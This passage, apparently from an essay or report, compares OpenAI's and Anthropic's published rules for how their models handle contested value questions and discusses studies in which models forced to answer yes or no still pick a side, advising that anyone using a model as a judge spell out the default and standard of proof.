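AI companies also publish rules for how their models should handle disputed questions of value. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions fairly, and not steer users towards an agenda of their own. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to give balanced information on contested questions and to be reticent about their own opinions on divisive subjects, as professionals are. Neither company wants its models to pretend that two sides are equal when the evidence clearly favours one.

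On a question such as whether to legalise assisted dying, both sets of rules therefore default to setting out the arguments and leaving the decision to the user. This favours neither speaker in the conversation, and both might accept it, because each would rather have an adviser who takes no side than one who argues for the other side. It may still have unequal effects, because an undecided legislator who asks for advice and receives a balanced summary may remain undecided, which leaves the existing law in place.

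A model can't follow this default if it is required to choose. Lee and colleagues told their models to answer exactly "yes" or "no" and not to refuse, abstain or hedge. The written answers in Huang's study left more room for hedging, but the models nearly always reached a decision when he asked for one. We therefore can't infer from a rule about volunteering opinions how a model will break a tie when it acts as a judge. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should state the default and the standard of proof in its instructions, then swap the two sides to check that the model applies them.
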